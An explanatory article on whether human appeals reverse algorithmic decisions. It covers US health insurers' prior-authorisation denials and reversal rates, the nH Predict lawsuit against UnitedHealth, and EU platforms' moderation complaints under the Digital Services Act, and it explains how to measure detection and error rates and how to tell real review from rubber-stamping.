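# Do human appeals reverse algorithmic decisions, and how can a review that never reverses be measured?

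## What happens when someone appeals an algorithm's decision?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that software recommends and a human approves. Insurers refuse to cover treatment this way, online platforms suspend accounts, welfare agencies stop payments and ride-hailing companies cut off drivers. The person affected can often appeal, which means asking someone to review the decision. Governments have come to treat appeals as a basic safeguard. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how Australia made "contestability" one of the eight principles of its AI ethics framework, and how European data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions. Whether the safeguard works depends on who reviews the decision, what they review and how willing they are to change the result.

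### One refusal, from the software to the courtroom

Dana Reyes, an invented patient, is 52, has private health insurance in the United States and is in a rehabilitation hospital after a stroke. Her doctor asks the insurer to pay for three more weeks. The insurer runs her file through software that compares her with past patients, predicts that she can go home in five days and recommends refusing coverage after that.

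A doctor on the insurer's staff opens the case and sees the algorithm's recommendation to refuse, a short summary and two buttons. This is first-line review, a human check of the algorithm's output before the decision takes effect. Changing the output would be an override, but she confirms the refusal. Nobody outside the company can tell whether she read the file first.

The insurer then sends a notice. US insurers must explain in writing why they refused and how the patient can dispute the refusal, according to CMS's *How to appeal a decision*, a leaflet from the federal agency that runs Medicare. Dana's letter gives "not medically necessary" as the reason and doesn't mention the software. Someone who doesn't know that a decision exists, why it went against her, or where to write will not appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite reports of US states that used algorithms and failed on all of these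 points. They also cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Many of the 230 had trouble. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never got an answer.

Dana does know where to write, and she has at least 180 days to file an internal appeal, which the insurer decides. The insurer then has 30 days to answer, or 60 if the patient has already received the care. Dana points out that her file lists a husband at home who can look after her, but he died last year. She also includes a letter from her neurologist about a second, smaller stroke, which the software never had as an input. Another doctor at the insurer reads all this and upholds the refusal.

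Dana can now go to an external appeal, in which an independent body decides. HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance site, describes the same two steps in *How to appeal an insurance company decision*. *Internal vs. External Appeals*, from the patient charity Triage Cancer, explains that the patient has four months to file, the reviewer has 45 days to decide, and the result binds the insurer. The fee is at most $25, according to HealthCare.gov's page *External review*, so money is not much of an obstacle at this stage. But Dana has only five days of cover left and can't wait 30 days for an internal appeal and another 45 for an external one. She uses the urgent track, which allows her to file both appeals at once and get an external answer within 72 hours. The external reviewer reverses the refusal.

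If she had lost, she could have gone to court. Lyons and colleagues say that cost, time and not knowing their legal rights keep people from doing so.

Other systems name these stages differently or have fewer of them. Large platforms in the European Union run an internal complaints system, and users can then go to an out-of-court dispute body. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making the decision and "human intervention" for a review requested afterwards by the affected person. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), warns organisations against confusing the two. The distinction matters because first-line review happens whether or not anyone complains, while an appeal happens only if somebody knows enough and has the energy to ask.

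### Contesting a decision versus doing better next time

Dana claims that the insurer got her case wrong. A rejected loan applicant who pays off a credit card and applies again is instead seeking what researchers call recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result from the same system. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the two by time, since recourse aims at a future decision and contesting aims at a past one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish them by what the person assumes. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right, while someone contesting it starts from the possibility that it was wrong.

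Contesting a decision requires different information from recourse, which means getting a better outcome next time. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant, and the company tells him that one more internship would have got him an interview. That helps if he wants to try again next year, but it doesn't tell him whether he would also have got the interview had he been white. Huang and Grote point out that recourse needs features a person can change, whereas a discrimination claim usually concerns features they can't. The company also has less reason to help him contest the decision. Giving advice on how to qualify does it little harm, but revealing evidence of its own error may lead to a loss of trust or a lawsuit.

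Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds on which a decision-maker should, by its own standards, reverse a decision. The data about the person may be wrong, as with Dana's husband. The system may have left out a fact that would have changed the result, as with the second stroke. Or other equally well-supported models may give a different answer for this person. Dana can't realistically discover this last ground, because she would need access to the models. Huang and Grote add that evidence can be strong enough to make somebody look at a decision again without being strong enough to overturn it. A US insurance customer has a right to a second look anyway, so Dana only has to meet the standard for overturning the decision.

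When a rejected loan applicant reapplies and succeeds, that success is never counted as a successful appeal, and the bank may have been right to turn him down the first time. An appeal can resemble a reapplication, though, when the appellant wins by sending in a new document. In that case, the original decision may have been reasonable given what was in the file at the time.

### Who made the decision in the first place?

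"An algorithm decided" can describe three arrangements, and an appeal does a different job in each.

In a fully automated system, software makes the decision and a human reviews it only if the person objects. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits in real time from customers' spending and repayment history. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that Uber used a similar process between 2018 and 2022, automatically deactivating drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and that drivers lost their Uber income while the accounts were off. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

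At Dana's insurer, the software instead recommends an outcome and a human signs it off. The reviewer starts with that recommendation and has to find a reason to reject it.

A human can also make the decision, using a score or a record as one input among others. In the ICO's example, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

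In practice, it can be hard to tell a solely automated decision from one a person makes with a tool's help. From 2017 police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor. The paper argues that a process becomes in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated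 decisions, apparently without realising it.

The arrangement affects what a successful appeal shows. At the bank, the employee who handles the complaint is the first human to see the case, so a reversal reflects on the software. At Dana's insurer, it reflects on both the software and the doctor who signed. In the HR manager's case, a reversal may have little to do with the software. Huang and Grote set this kind of case aside as too complicated for their account, because a person can misuse a good prediction or use discretion to make up for a bad one, and an appellant has to understand both the prediction and how the person used it. Many published appeal figures pool all these arrangements or cover decisions in which the algorithm's share is unknown. Such figures measure how an institution's decisions fare on appeal, not how an algorithm performs.

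### Sixty per cent or six per cent?

In an invented year at Dana's insurer, the software recommends 10,200 refusals. First-line reviewers change 200 of them, and 10,000 people get refusal letters. Of these, 1,000 file an internal appeal, and the insurer changes its decision, wholly or partly, in 600 cases.

A patients' group can say that the insurer reversed 60% of the refusals that patients appealed. The insurer can say that it reversed only 6% of all its refusals, or that 94% of them stood. All these figures are correct, because patients appealed only 10% of refusals, and 60% of 10% is 6%. But "stood" can suggest that the refusals were reviewed and upheld, when 9,000 of the 9,400 that stood were never appealed.

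Neither side has said how many of the refusals were wrong. To find out, someone has to judge them by a standard independent of the appeal. Suppose a panel of outside doctors examines all 10,000 refusals and finds that 2,000 were wrong. The 1,000 appealed refusals include 800 of the wrong ones and 200 correct ones. The insurer's appeal reviewers reversed 560 of those 800 wrong refusals and 40 of the 200 correct ones.

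| Rate | Definition | In the invented year |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs that first-line reviewers change, divided by all outputs they review | 200 of 10,200 recommended refusals, about 2% |
| Appeal rate | Appeals filed, divided by adverse decisions that people could have appealed | 1,000 of 10,000, or 10% |
| Reversal rate | Appeals that change the decision, wholly or partly, divided by appeals decided | 600 of 1,000, or 60% |
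| Error rate | Wrong decisions, by an independent standard, divided by all decisions in a stated set | 2,000 of 10,000, or 20% |
| Detection rate | Wrong decisions that a reviewer changes, divided by wrong decisions put before that reviewer | 560 of 800, or 70% |
| False-reversal rate | Correct decisions that a reviewer changes, divided by correct decisions put before that reviewer | 40 of 200, or 20% |

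An insurer's ordinary records would supply the first three rows. The last three require the outside panel. Without it, nobody could estimate the 2,000 errors from the 600 reversals, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people refused. The panel also lets us calculate that appeals corrected 560 of the 2,000 wrong refusals, or 28%, which is arguably the figure a patient would most like to know.

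The reversal rate is the number of reversals divided by the number of appeals decided, not the number filed. If 100 of the 1,000 appellants had withdrawn before a decision, the same 600 reversals would have given a rate of 67% instead of 60%. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires online platforms to count complaints that ended with the decision upheld, partially reversed or reversed, and to count separately those that never led to a decision. Platforms report the accuracy of their automated tools elsewhere in the same template, so the Commission does not treat reversals as a substitute for errors. It does not ask platforms to split complaint outcomes by whether software or a human made the original decision, so nobody can calculate a reversal rate for automated decisions from those numbers alone.

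An error rate also depends on what counts as wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues separate two senses. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is wrong by the bank's own principle. But the bank can't see the future, so it uses facts such as age and salary to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant will repay, and lends if *p* is above some threshold *t*. If *t* is 0.9 and an applicant's true probability, given those facts, is 0.8, then refusing her follows the bank's policy correctly, even if she is one of the eight in ten who would have repaid. Counting that refusal as an error gives a higher error rate than judging the bank on what it could have known, so an error rate means little unless its author says which standard the judges applied.

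### When a review changes nothing

A review is a rubber stamp if its outcome does not depend on whether the decision is right. In the table's terms, its detection rate equals its false-reversal rate. The appeal reviewers at Dana's insurer are not a rubber stamp, because they reverse 70% of wrong refusals and only 20% of correct ones, although they still miss 30% of the wrong refusals.

A rubber stamp is usually a reviewer who approves everything, but the term also covers one who reverses decisions without considering whether they were right. A reviewer who tossed a coin would reverse half the wrong decisions and half the right ones. A platform that restored every account whose owner complained would have a reversal rate of 100% without checking anything, so a high reversal rate does not show that anyone is weighing the merits.

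A reversal rate of zero is harder to interpret. If some of the decisions a reviewer saw were wrong and she changed none, her detection rate is zero and she is a rubber stamp. If all of them were right, her detection rate is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the number of wrong decisions, which is zero. She may have read every page, but her record would still show only confirmations, just as a rubber stamp's would.

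For any appeal system, we need to find out whether appeals change outcomes and, when they do not, what would show that the review is real.

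## How often do US health insurers reverse denials on appeal?

The best public figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, which is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. The government pays each insurer a fixed sum per member, so the insurer keeps the money it saves by refusing care. In 2024, these insurers changed about four in five of the refusals that patients or their doctors appealed. But few people appealed, and success depended heavily on the type of care and the insurer.

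### Prior authorisation and the appeal ladder

Most of the figures concern prior authorisation, where the insurer must approve care before the patient gets it. Insurers use it to avoid paying for unnecessary treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, about 99% of Medicare Advantage members need it for at least some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare requires it for only a few services, though a pilot called WISeR is now testing AI-assisted prior authorisation for several more.

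If a Medicare Advantage insurer denies a request, the patient or the doctor can file an internal appeal. If the insurer upholds its denial, it must forward the case to an outside body, the Independent Review Entity, even if the patient doesn't ask. Dana, the invented patient with ordinary private insurance, had to file her own external appeal. If the entity overturns the denial, the insurer must authorise the care. Otherwise, the patient can appeal at two more levels and then go to federal court.

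Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, has no automatic outside review. States pay private plans to cover most members, which is called Medicaid managed care. A member can appeal to the plan and then request a state hearing, but the hearing officer need not consult an independent doctor. The US health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG) surveyed 37 states for *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023). Only 14 of them also offered a review by outside medical experts, and the patient had to request it. Plans that individuals buy on the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace also lack automatic outside review.

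### Four in five appeals, one in eleven denials

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%) of them. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving 3.6 million unappealed. The insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals changed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000.

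Both the denials and the reversals include partial ones. An insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions has partly denied the request, and approving two more on appeal counts as a reversal.

The reversal rate has stayed above 80% every year since 2019, while the appeal rate has risen from 7.5% to 11.5%. If the added appeals had been weaker than the earlier ones, the reversal rate should have dropped. It didn't, which suggests that many people with good cases still don't appeal. This evidence is weak, because insurers may also have changed what they deny or how readily they reverse denials.

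Reversal rates vary widely between insurers. In 2024, Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, reversed 51.0% of appealed denials, while Centene reversed 95.5%. Rates also vary by type of service. Traditional Medicare, where the government runs the process, reversed 28.7% of first-level appeals in 2022, but the rate was 63.9% for medical equipment and supplies and 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services. An insurer's overall rate therefore depends partly on which services its members ask for.

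### Why 67% in 2025 isn't a fall from 81%

A federal rule makes insurers in several programmes publish their prior authorisation figures. They posted the first set, for 2025, by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the largest insurers' figures, which show that these insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the ACA Marketplace.

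Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 81% of appealed denials in the 2024 data and 67% in the 2025 data, but these figures don't show that the rate fell, because they cover different insurers and different kinds of appeals. The 2024 figure comes from data that all Medicare Advantage insurers must send to CMS, whereas the 2025 figure covers six large insurers with 69% of the members. The 2025 figure also leaves out urgent requests, because insurers didn't have to publish appeal results for those. The 2024 figure includes only the insurers' own reconsiderations. For 2025, CMS told insurers to include external appeals too, but it seems to have added that instruction only in early 2026, so some insurers may not have followed it.

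KFF also had to average the 2025 figures differently, which alone could produce a large gap. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals behind them, so KFF weighted each percentage by membership. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One decides 9,000 appeals and reverses the denial in 90% of them, and the other decides 1,000 and reverses the denial in 40%. Together they reverse 8,500 of 10,000 denials, or 85%, but weighting their percentages by membership gives 65%.

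Kaiser resembles the second insurer in this example. In 2024 its members made few requests and appealed only 1.6% of its denials, so it hardly affected a rate based on counting appeals. The 2025 average weights Kaiser by its full membership, and Kaiser reversed only 40% of appealed denials. Centene, at the other end of the range, still reversed more than 90%. Medicare Advantage insurers may have become less willing to reverse denials in 2025, but comparing the 2024 rate with the 2025 average can't show whether they did.

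Comparing programmes within 2025 is safer, since KFF used the same method for all of them, but each average combines insurers with very different reversal rates. In Medicaid, UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials, while the other insurers with usable figures reversed between 22% and 48%. In the Marketplace, rates ranged from 16% at Health Care Service Corporation to 54% at Centene. The programmes also cover different people, who need different care.

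CMS has proposed requiring insurers to publish the counts along with the percentages, which would fix the averaging problem, but the proposal would not require them to break the figures down by type of service. In Medicare Advantage, CMS is running a voluntary pilot that collects such a breakdown, and it expects to make this reporting mandatory from 2027. The data won't be available for several years, so for now the Inspector General's most recent work gives the best idea of how much the type of service matters.

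### Skilled nursing homes and rehabilitation hospitals

After a serious illness or operation, many older patients need somewhere to recover before going home. A skilled nursing facility provides daily nursing or therapy. An inpatient rehabilitation facility is a hospital that provides more intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. A long-term acute care hospital takes patients with several serious conditions, who stay for more than 25 days on average.

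In June 2026 the Inspector General published two studies of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, long-term acute care hospitals and rehabilitation hospitals. They covered 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024, with 29.3 million members, about 86% of the programme, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care and 43% for rehabilitation.

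KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports how often insurers denied each kind of request and how often patients appealed. Multiplying the appeal rate by the reversal rate gives the share of all denials that were reversed on appeal.

| Type of request | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed on appeal |
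|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

A type of care with a low reversal rate can still have more people getting care through appeals. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing and 36% for long-term acute care. But patients appealed long-term acute care denials twice as often, so appeals reversed a similar share of all denials, 17% for skilled nursing and 13% for long-term acute care. Insurers also denied a far larger share of long-term acute care requests. As a result, appeals led insurers to approve about eight of every 100 requests for long-term acute care, compared with about two of every 100 for skilled nursing.

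The Inspector General took the 95% as a sign that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and worried about the denials that nobody appealed. That seems reasonable, because if insurers reverse 19 of every 20 appealed denials, their first decisions, or the files they based them on, must often have been inadequate. But some of the original requests may have lacked the required documents, as KFF points out. The Inspector General has not yet examined the case files but plans to review a sample, according to TechTarget.

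Winning an appeal doesn't undo all the harm of a denial. Initial denials delayed care by five or six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in the hospital.

Reversal rates varied as much between insurers as between types of care. For rehabilitation hospitals, they ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, though all insurers must apply Medicare's coverage rules. Initial denial rates for long-term acute care also varied. CVS denied 80% of requests, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, while the other 16 insurers together denied 42%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Some insurers may get sicker patients or worse paperwork, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole range. The Inspector General asked CMS to find out the reasons and to collect data on individual requests, including who processed them.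 CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with these recommendations and has not yet carried out either.

### External appeals in New York

Outside Medicare, the longest recent series of external appeals comes from New York. In a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues examined 51,394 cases closed between May 2019 and December 2025. Reviewers reversed 46.7% of the denials, according to MHANYS's *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts*. The rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025, and ranged from 30% to 78% depending on the kind of case.

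This rise is better evidence of a real change than the two KFF figures, since it comes from one state's records over time. The cause is less clear. Insurers may have become stricter or worse at deciding. Patients and doctors may have become better at choosing which cases to take further and arguing them, or reviewers may have become more sympathetic. Healthcare Dive lists human error, outdated clinical criteria and misconduct by insurers as possible reasons for the denials themselves.

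More people appealed, and a larger share of them won. The number of appeals grew from 4,128 in 2019 to 9,805 in 2025, but the 2019 cases start on 31 May. A full year would probably have had around 7,000.

A second study found almost the same overall result. Researchers at the University of California San Francisco examined 51,236 independent reviews in California, New York, Washington and Oregon between 2019 and 2023. Reviewers reversed 46% of the denials, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. But New York supplied 33,259 of these cases, so the two studies largely cover the same appeals.

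Independent reviewers disagree with the insurer nearly half the time. This is stronger evidence of bad denials than insurers' reversals of their own decisions, because the reviewers have no reason to give in just to end a dispute. But the cases they see are far from typical, since in each one the insurer had already refused to reverse the denial and someone still thought it worth appealing further.

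### Which of these denials came from an algorithm?

None of these datasets separates AI-driven denials from other denials. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Until someone collects such data, any reversal rate for AI-driven denials in US health insurance is a guess.

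When people guess at an algorithm's role in denials, they most often guess about naviHealth. This UnitedHealth Group subsidiary uses an algorithm named nH Predict and processes requests for UnitedHealth's plans and other insurers. In the Inspector General's study, naviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, connects that figure to the algorithm in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*.

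The connection is weaker than it looks. naviHealth handled half the requests and denied 14% of them, so it must have issued about 58% of all the skilled nursing denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as everyone else's, insurers must have reversed about 92% of the other appealed denials for the overall rate to reach 95%. So insurers reversed nearly all appealed skilled nursing denials, whoever had issued them. The Inspector General did not record which requests involved an algorithm, at naviHealth or elsewhere, and some of the other requests may have involved one too. According to TechTarget, the Inspector General suggested that contractors' denials may be reversed more often because the contractor and the insurer follow different policies or procedures.

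The algorithm, nH Predict, is central to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. According to the same article, nH Predict compares each patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

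Lokken's insurer approved his admission and later stopped paying, whereas the Inspector General's study counted refusals to approve admission. Even a perfect breakdown of the 97% by algorithm would therefore not show how often naviHealth wrongly cut stays short.

In a widely reported claim, the families allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and that UnitedHealth kept using it because the company knew only about 0.2% of members would appeal, as reported in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. The families derived the 90% from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it isn't an error rate, and no court has accepted it. By their own numbers, if the insurer denied 10,000 people, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, which reveals very little about the other 9,980. The 0.2% is also far below the 18% appeal rate that the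 Inspector General found for skilled nursing admissions, though people may appeal less often when an insurer ends a stay than when it refuses one.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a planning tool that gives care coordinators and nursing facilities extra information, and that it doesn't decide anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, may approve care but may not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is necessary sends the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

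Even if that is all true, the software could affect who gets denied, because a coordinator who sees a prediction of 17 days may be quicker to refer a patient to a doctor on day 18. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, a doctor's signature on every denial wouldn't show how much the algorithm influenced the decision. But the families have to prove their allegations, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all of them.

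The court may never rule on whether the denials were medically wrong. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim threw out most of the claims but let those based on contract law go ahead. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke the promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families argue that members paid premiums for a review process that nH Predict replaced. They could win or lose that argument regardless of how many denials were medically wrong.

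The case could still produce evidence that no public dataset contains. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents include material on how naviHealth built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors.

A trial is at least a year away. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set 6 December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may slip. At a hearing on 1 September, she let UnitedHealth amend its answer, gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts, and told both sides to propose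 new dates for the remaining deadlines, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on 4 September.

### Does automatic review make insurers more careful?

Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more of their denials than Medicaid plans do. The Inspector General's 2023 report suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers may look harder at appeals because they know an independent reviewer will see any denial they uphold. The report calls this a sentinel effect.

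In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of appealed denials, and Medicaid plans reversed 36%. The Independent Review Entity then reversed only 9% of the denials that Medicare Advantage insurers had upheld. In Medicaid, where patients had to request an external medical review, reviewers reversed 46%. We would expect the lower external reversal rate in Medicare Advantage if its insurers had already caught most of their own mistakes.

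But the 9% and the 46% come from differently selected cases. The Independent Review Entity gets every denial that an insurer upholds, including hopeless cases. In the states that offered external review in Medicaid, patients sent only 5% of upheld denials to it, and those were presumably among the patients' strongest cases. Medicaid reviewers could therefore reverse a much higher share of denials even if the Medicaid plans had handled appeals just as carefully.

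By a rough calculation for 2019, independent reviewers reversed almost the same number of denials per 100 appeals in Medicare Advantage, where their review is automatic, as in Medicaid. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82 denials and sent the other 18 to the independent reviewer, which reversed about 1.6. Medicaid plans reversed 36 and upheld 64. If patients took 5% of those 64 to external review and won 46% of the time, reviewers reversed about 1.5. So if automatic review helps patients, it does so almost entirely by changing what insurers do before the reviewer gets the case.

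KFF has a less flattering explanation for the change. An independent reviewer's disagreement with an insurer counts against the insurer's star rating, the government's score for the quality of its plans. High scores can bring bonuses of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, as Reuters reported in Boursorama's *UnitedHealth intente un procès contre le gouvernement américain*. An insurer that expects few patients to appeal could deny freely and then give in to those who do. It would reverse most appealed denials and lose few cases before the independent reviewer, just as a careful insurer would.

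The two explanations differ on what happens to correct denials. A careful insurer would uphold them on appeal, while an insurer that wanted to avoid outside review would also reverse many of them. To tell the two apart, an independent reviewer would have to judge a sample of the appealed cases, including those in which the insurer reversed its denial.

In the Inspector General's figures, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed appealed denials more often for less expensive types of care, which fits the idea that they give in when it is cheap. They reversed 95% for skilled nursing stays, for which traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 in 2023, 43% for rehabilitation hospitals ($24,000) and 36% for long-term acute care ($43,000). But these are only three data points, and the need for a more expensive kind of hospital may be harder to prove.

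Automatic review can't be the main reason for all the variation, either. It applies throughout Medicare Advantage, yet the reversal rate for rehabilitation hospitals ranges from 14% to 86% depending on the insurer, a wider gap than the one between Medicare Advantage and Medicaid that the Inspector General set out to explain. An insurer can also reverse most appealed denials without automatic review. UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid in 2025, where no federal rule sends the rest to an outside reviewer. Centene reversed over 90% in Medicare Advantage and only 54% in the Marketplace, which suggests that automatic review raises reversal rates, but its members in the two programmes differ in age and health.

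The Inspector General's suggestion is plausible but unproven, and it concerns only the insurer's decision on appeal. Automatic review starts only after somebody appeals. In 2024 nobody appealed 88.5% of Medicare Advantage denials, so an insurer had little reason to worry about independent review when it first denied a request.

In 2023 the Inspector General recommended that CMS require automatic external review in Medicaid too, and CMS did not say whether it agreed. If states introduced it in different years, researchers could check whether the same insurers began reversing more denials in the states that adopted it first. They could also have outside doctors judge whether the extra reversals were right.

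## How often do online platforms reverse moderation decisions?

Large online platforms in the European Union must report how much of their moderation they automate and how often they reverse a decision after a complaint, whereas health insurers don't report which of their denials involved an algorithm. In the second half of 2025, the platforms reversed about 39% of the decisions they reconsidered, but the rate ranged from under 10% at YouTube to over 90% at the shopping site SHEIN. Very few users then took their complaint to an independent body, and the platform often changed nothing when they won.

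### Two ways to complain

Platforms moderate content by removing posts, showing them to fewer people, stopping them from earning money or closing accounts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users two ways to challenge these decisions without going to court.

Article 20 requires platforms to run a free internal complaints system. It is open to people who posted something and to people who reported a post that the platform left up. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Software can therefore remove a video without a human reviewing it first, but a human must be involved once somebody complains. The article sets no minimum time for that person to spend on the case.

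Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body. National regulators have certified nine of these bodies across eight countries, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user normally pays nothing. Unlike Dana's external reviewer, who could bind her insurer, a dispute body can't force a platform to change its decision. The platform only has to engage in good faith.

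### From 10% at YouTube to 94% at SHEIN

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through internal complaints, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. These totals come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Comparing platforms was difficult until recently because each reported in its own format and categories. The reports for the second half of 2025 are the first to use a common template, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the complaint figures for the very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms reported outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed their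 decisions in 17.7 million of them (39.1%).

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

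Maynard left Google Search out of the 39.1% because it reported no outcomes for the 17.8 million complaints it received in the same half-year. Counting those complaints as decided but not reversed would cut the overall rate to 28%. The Commission does not explain how it treated such cases, so the increase from its earlier 30% to 39.1% doesn't show that platforms have become more willing to reverse decisions.

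Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) allows a partial check of Maynard's figures. For the first half of 2025, its tables that cover Facebook alone add up to about 6.7 million complaints from people whose own posts, listings or accounts Facebook had restricted. Facebook reversed 27% of those decisions, close to Maynard's 30.1% for the following six months. The 27% is approximate because Facebook counts a reversal when it happens, even if the complaint came in an earlier period. The rates for YouTube and SHEIN, at the two ends of the range, come only from Maynard's compilation.

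### Why do the rates differ so much?

How often platforms reverse a removal depends partly on why the post was removed. On Facebook, the share of contested removals that ended with the post back online ranged from 12% for hateful conduct to 94% for cybersecurity, which covers such things as malicious links. A filter that wrongly blocks a harmless link may block it thousands of times, and correcting that mistake takes little judgement. It is harder to decide whether a joke about a nationality is hateful, so a second reviewer may be more inclined to let the first decision stand.

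Maynard suggests that the rates follow the platforms' business models, since the shopping sites are at the top of the table. But selling products can't by itself explain a rate above 90%, because Facebook runs a marketplace too, and in the first half of 2025 it restored only 8% of the removed listings that sellers complained about.

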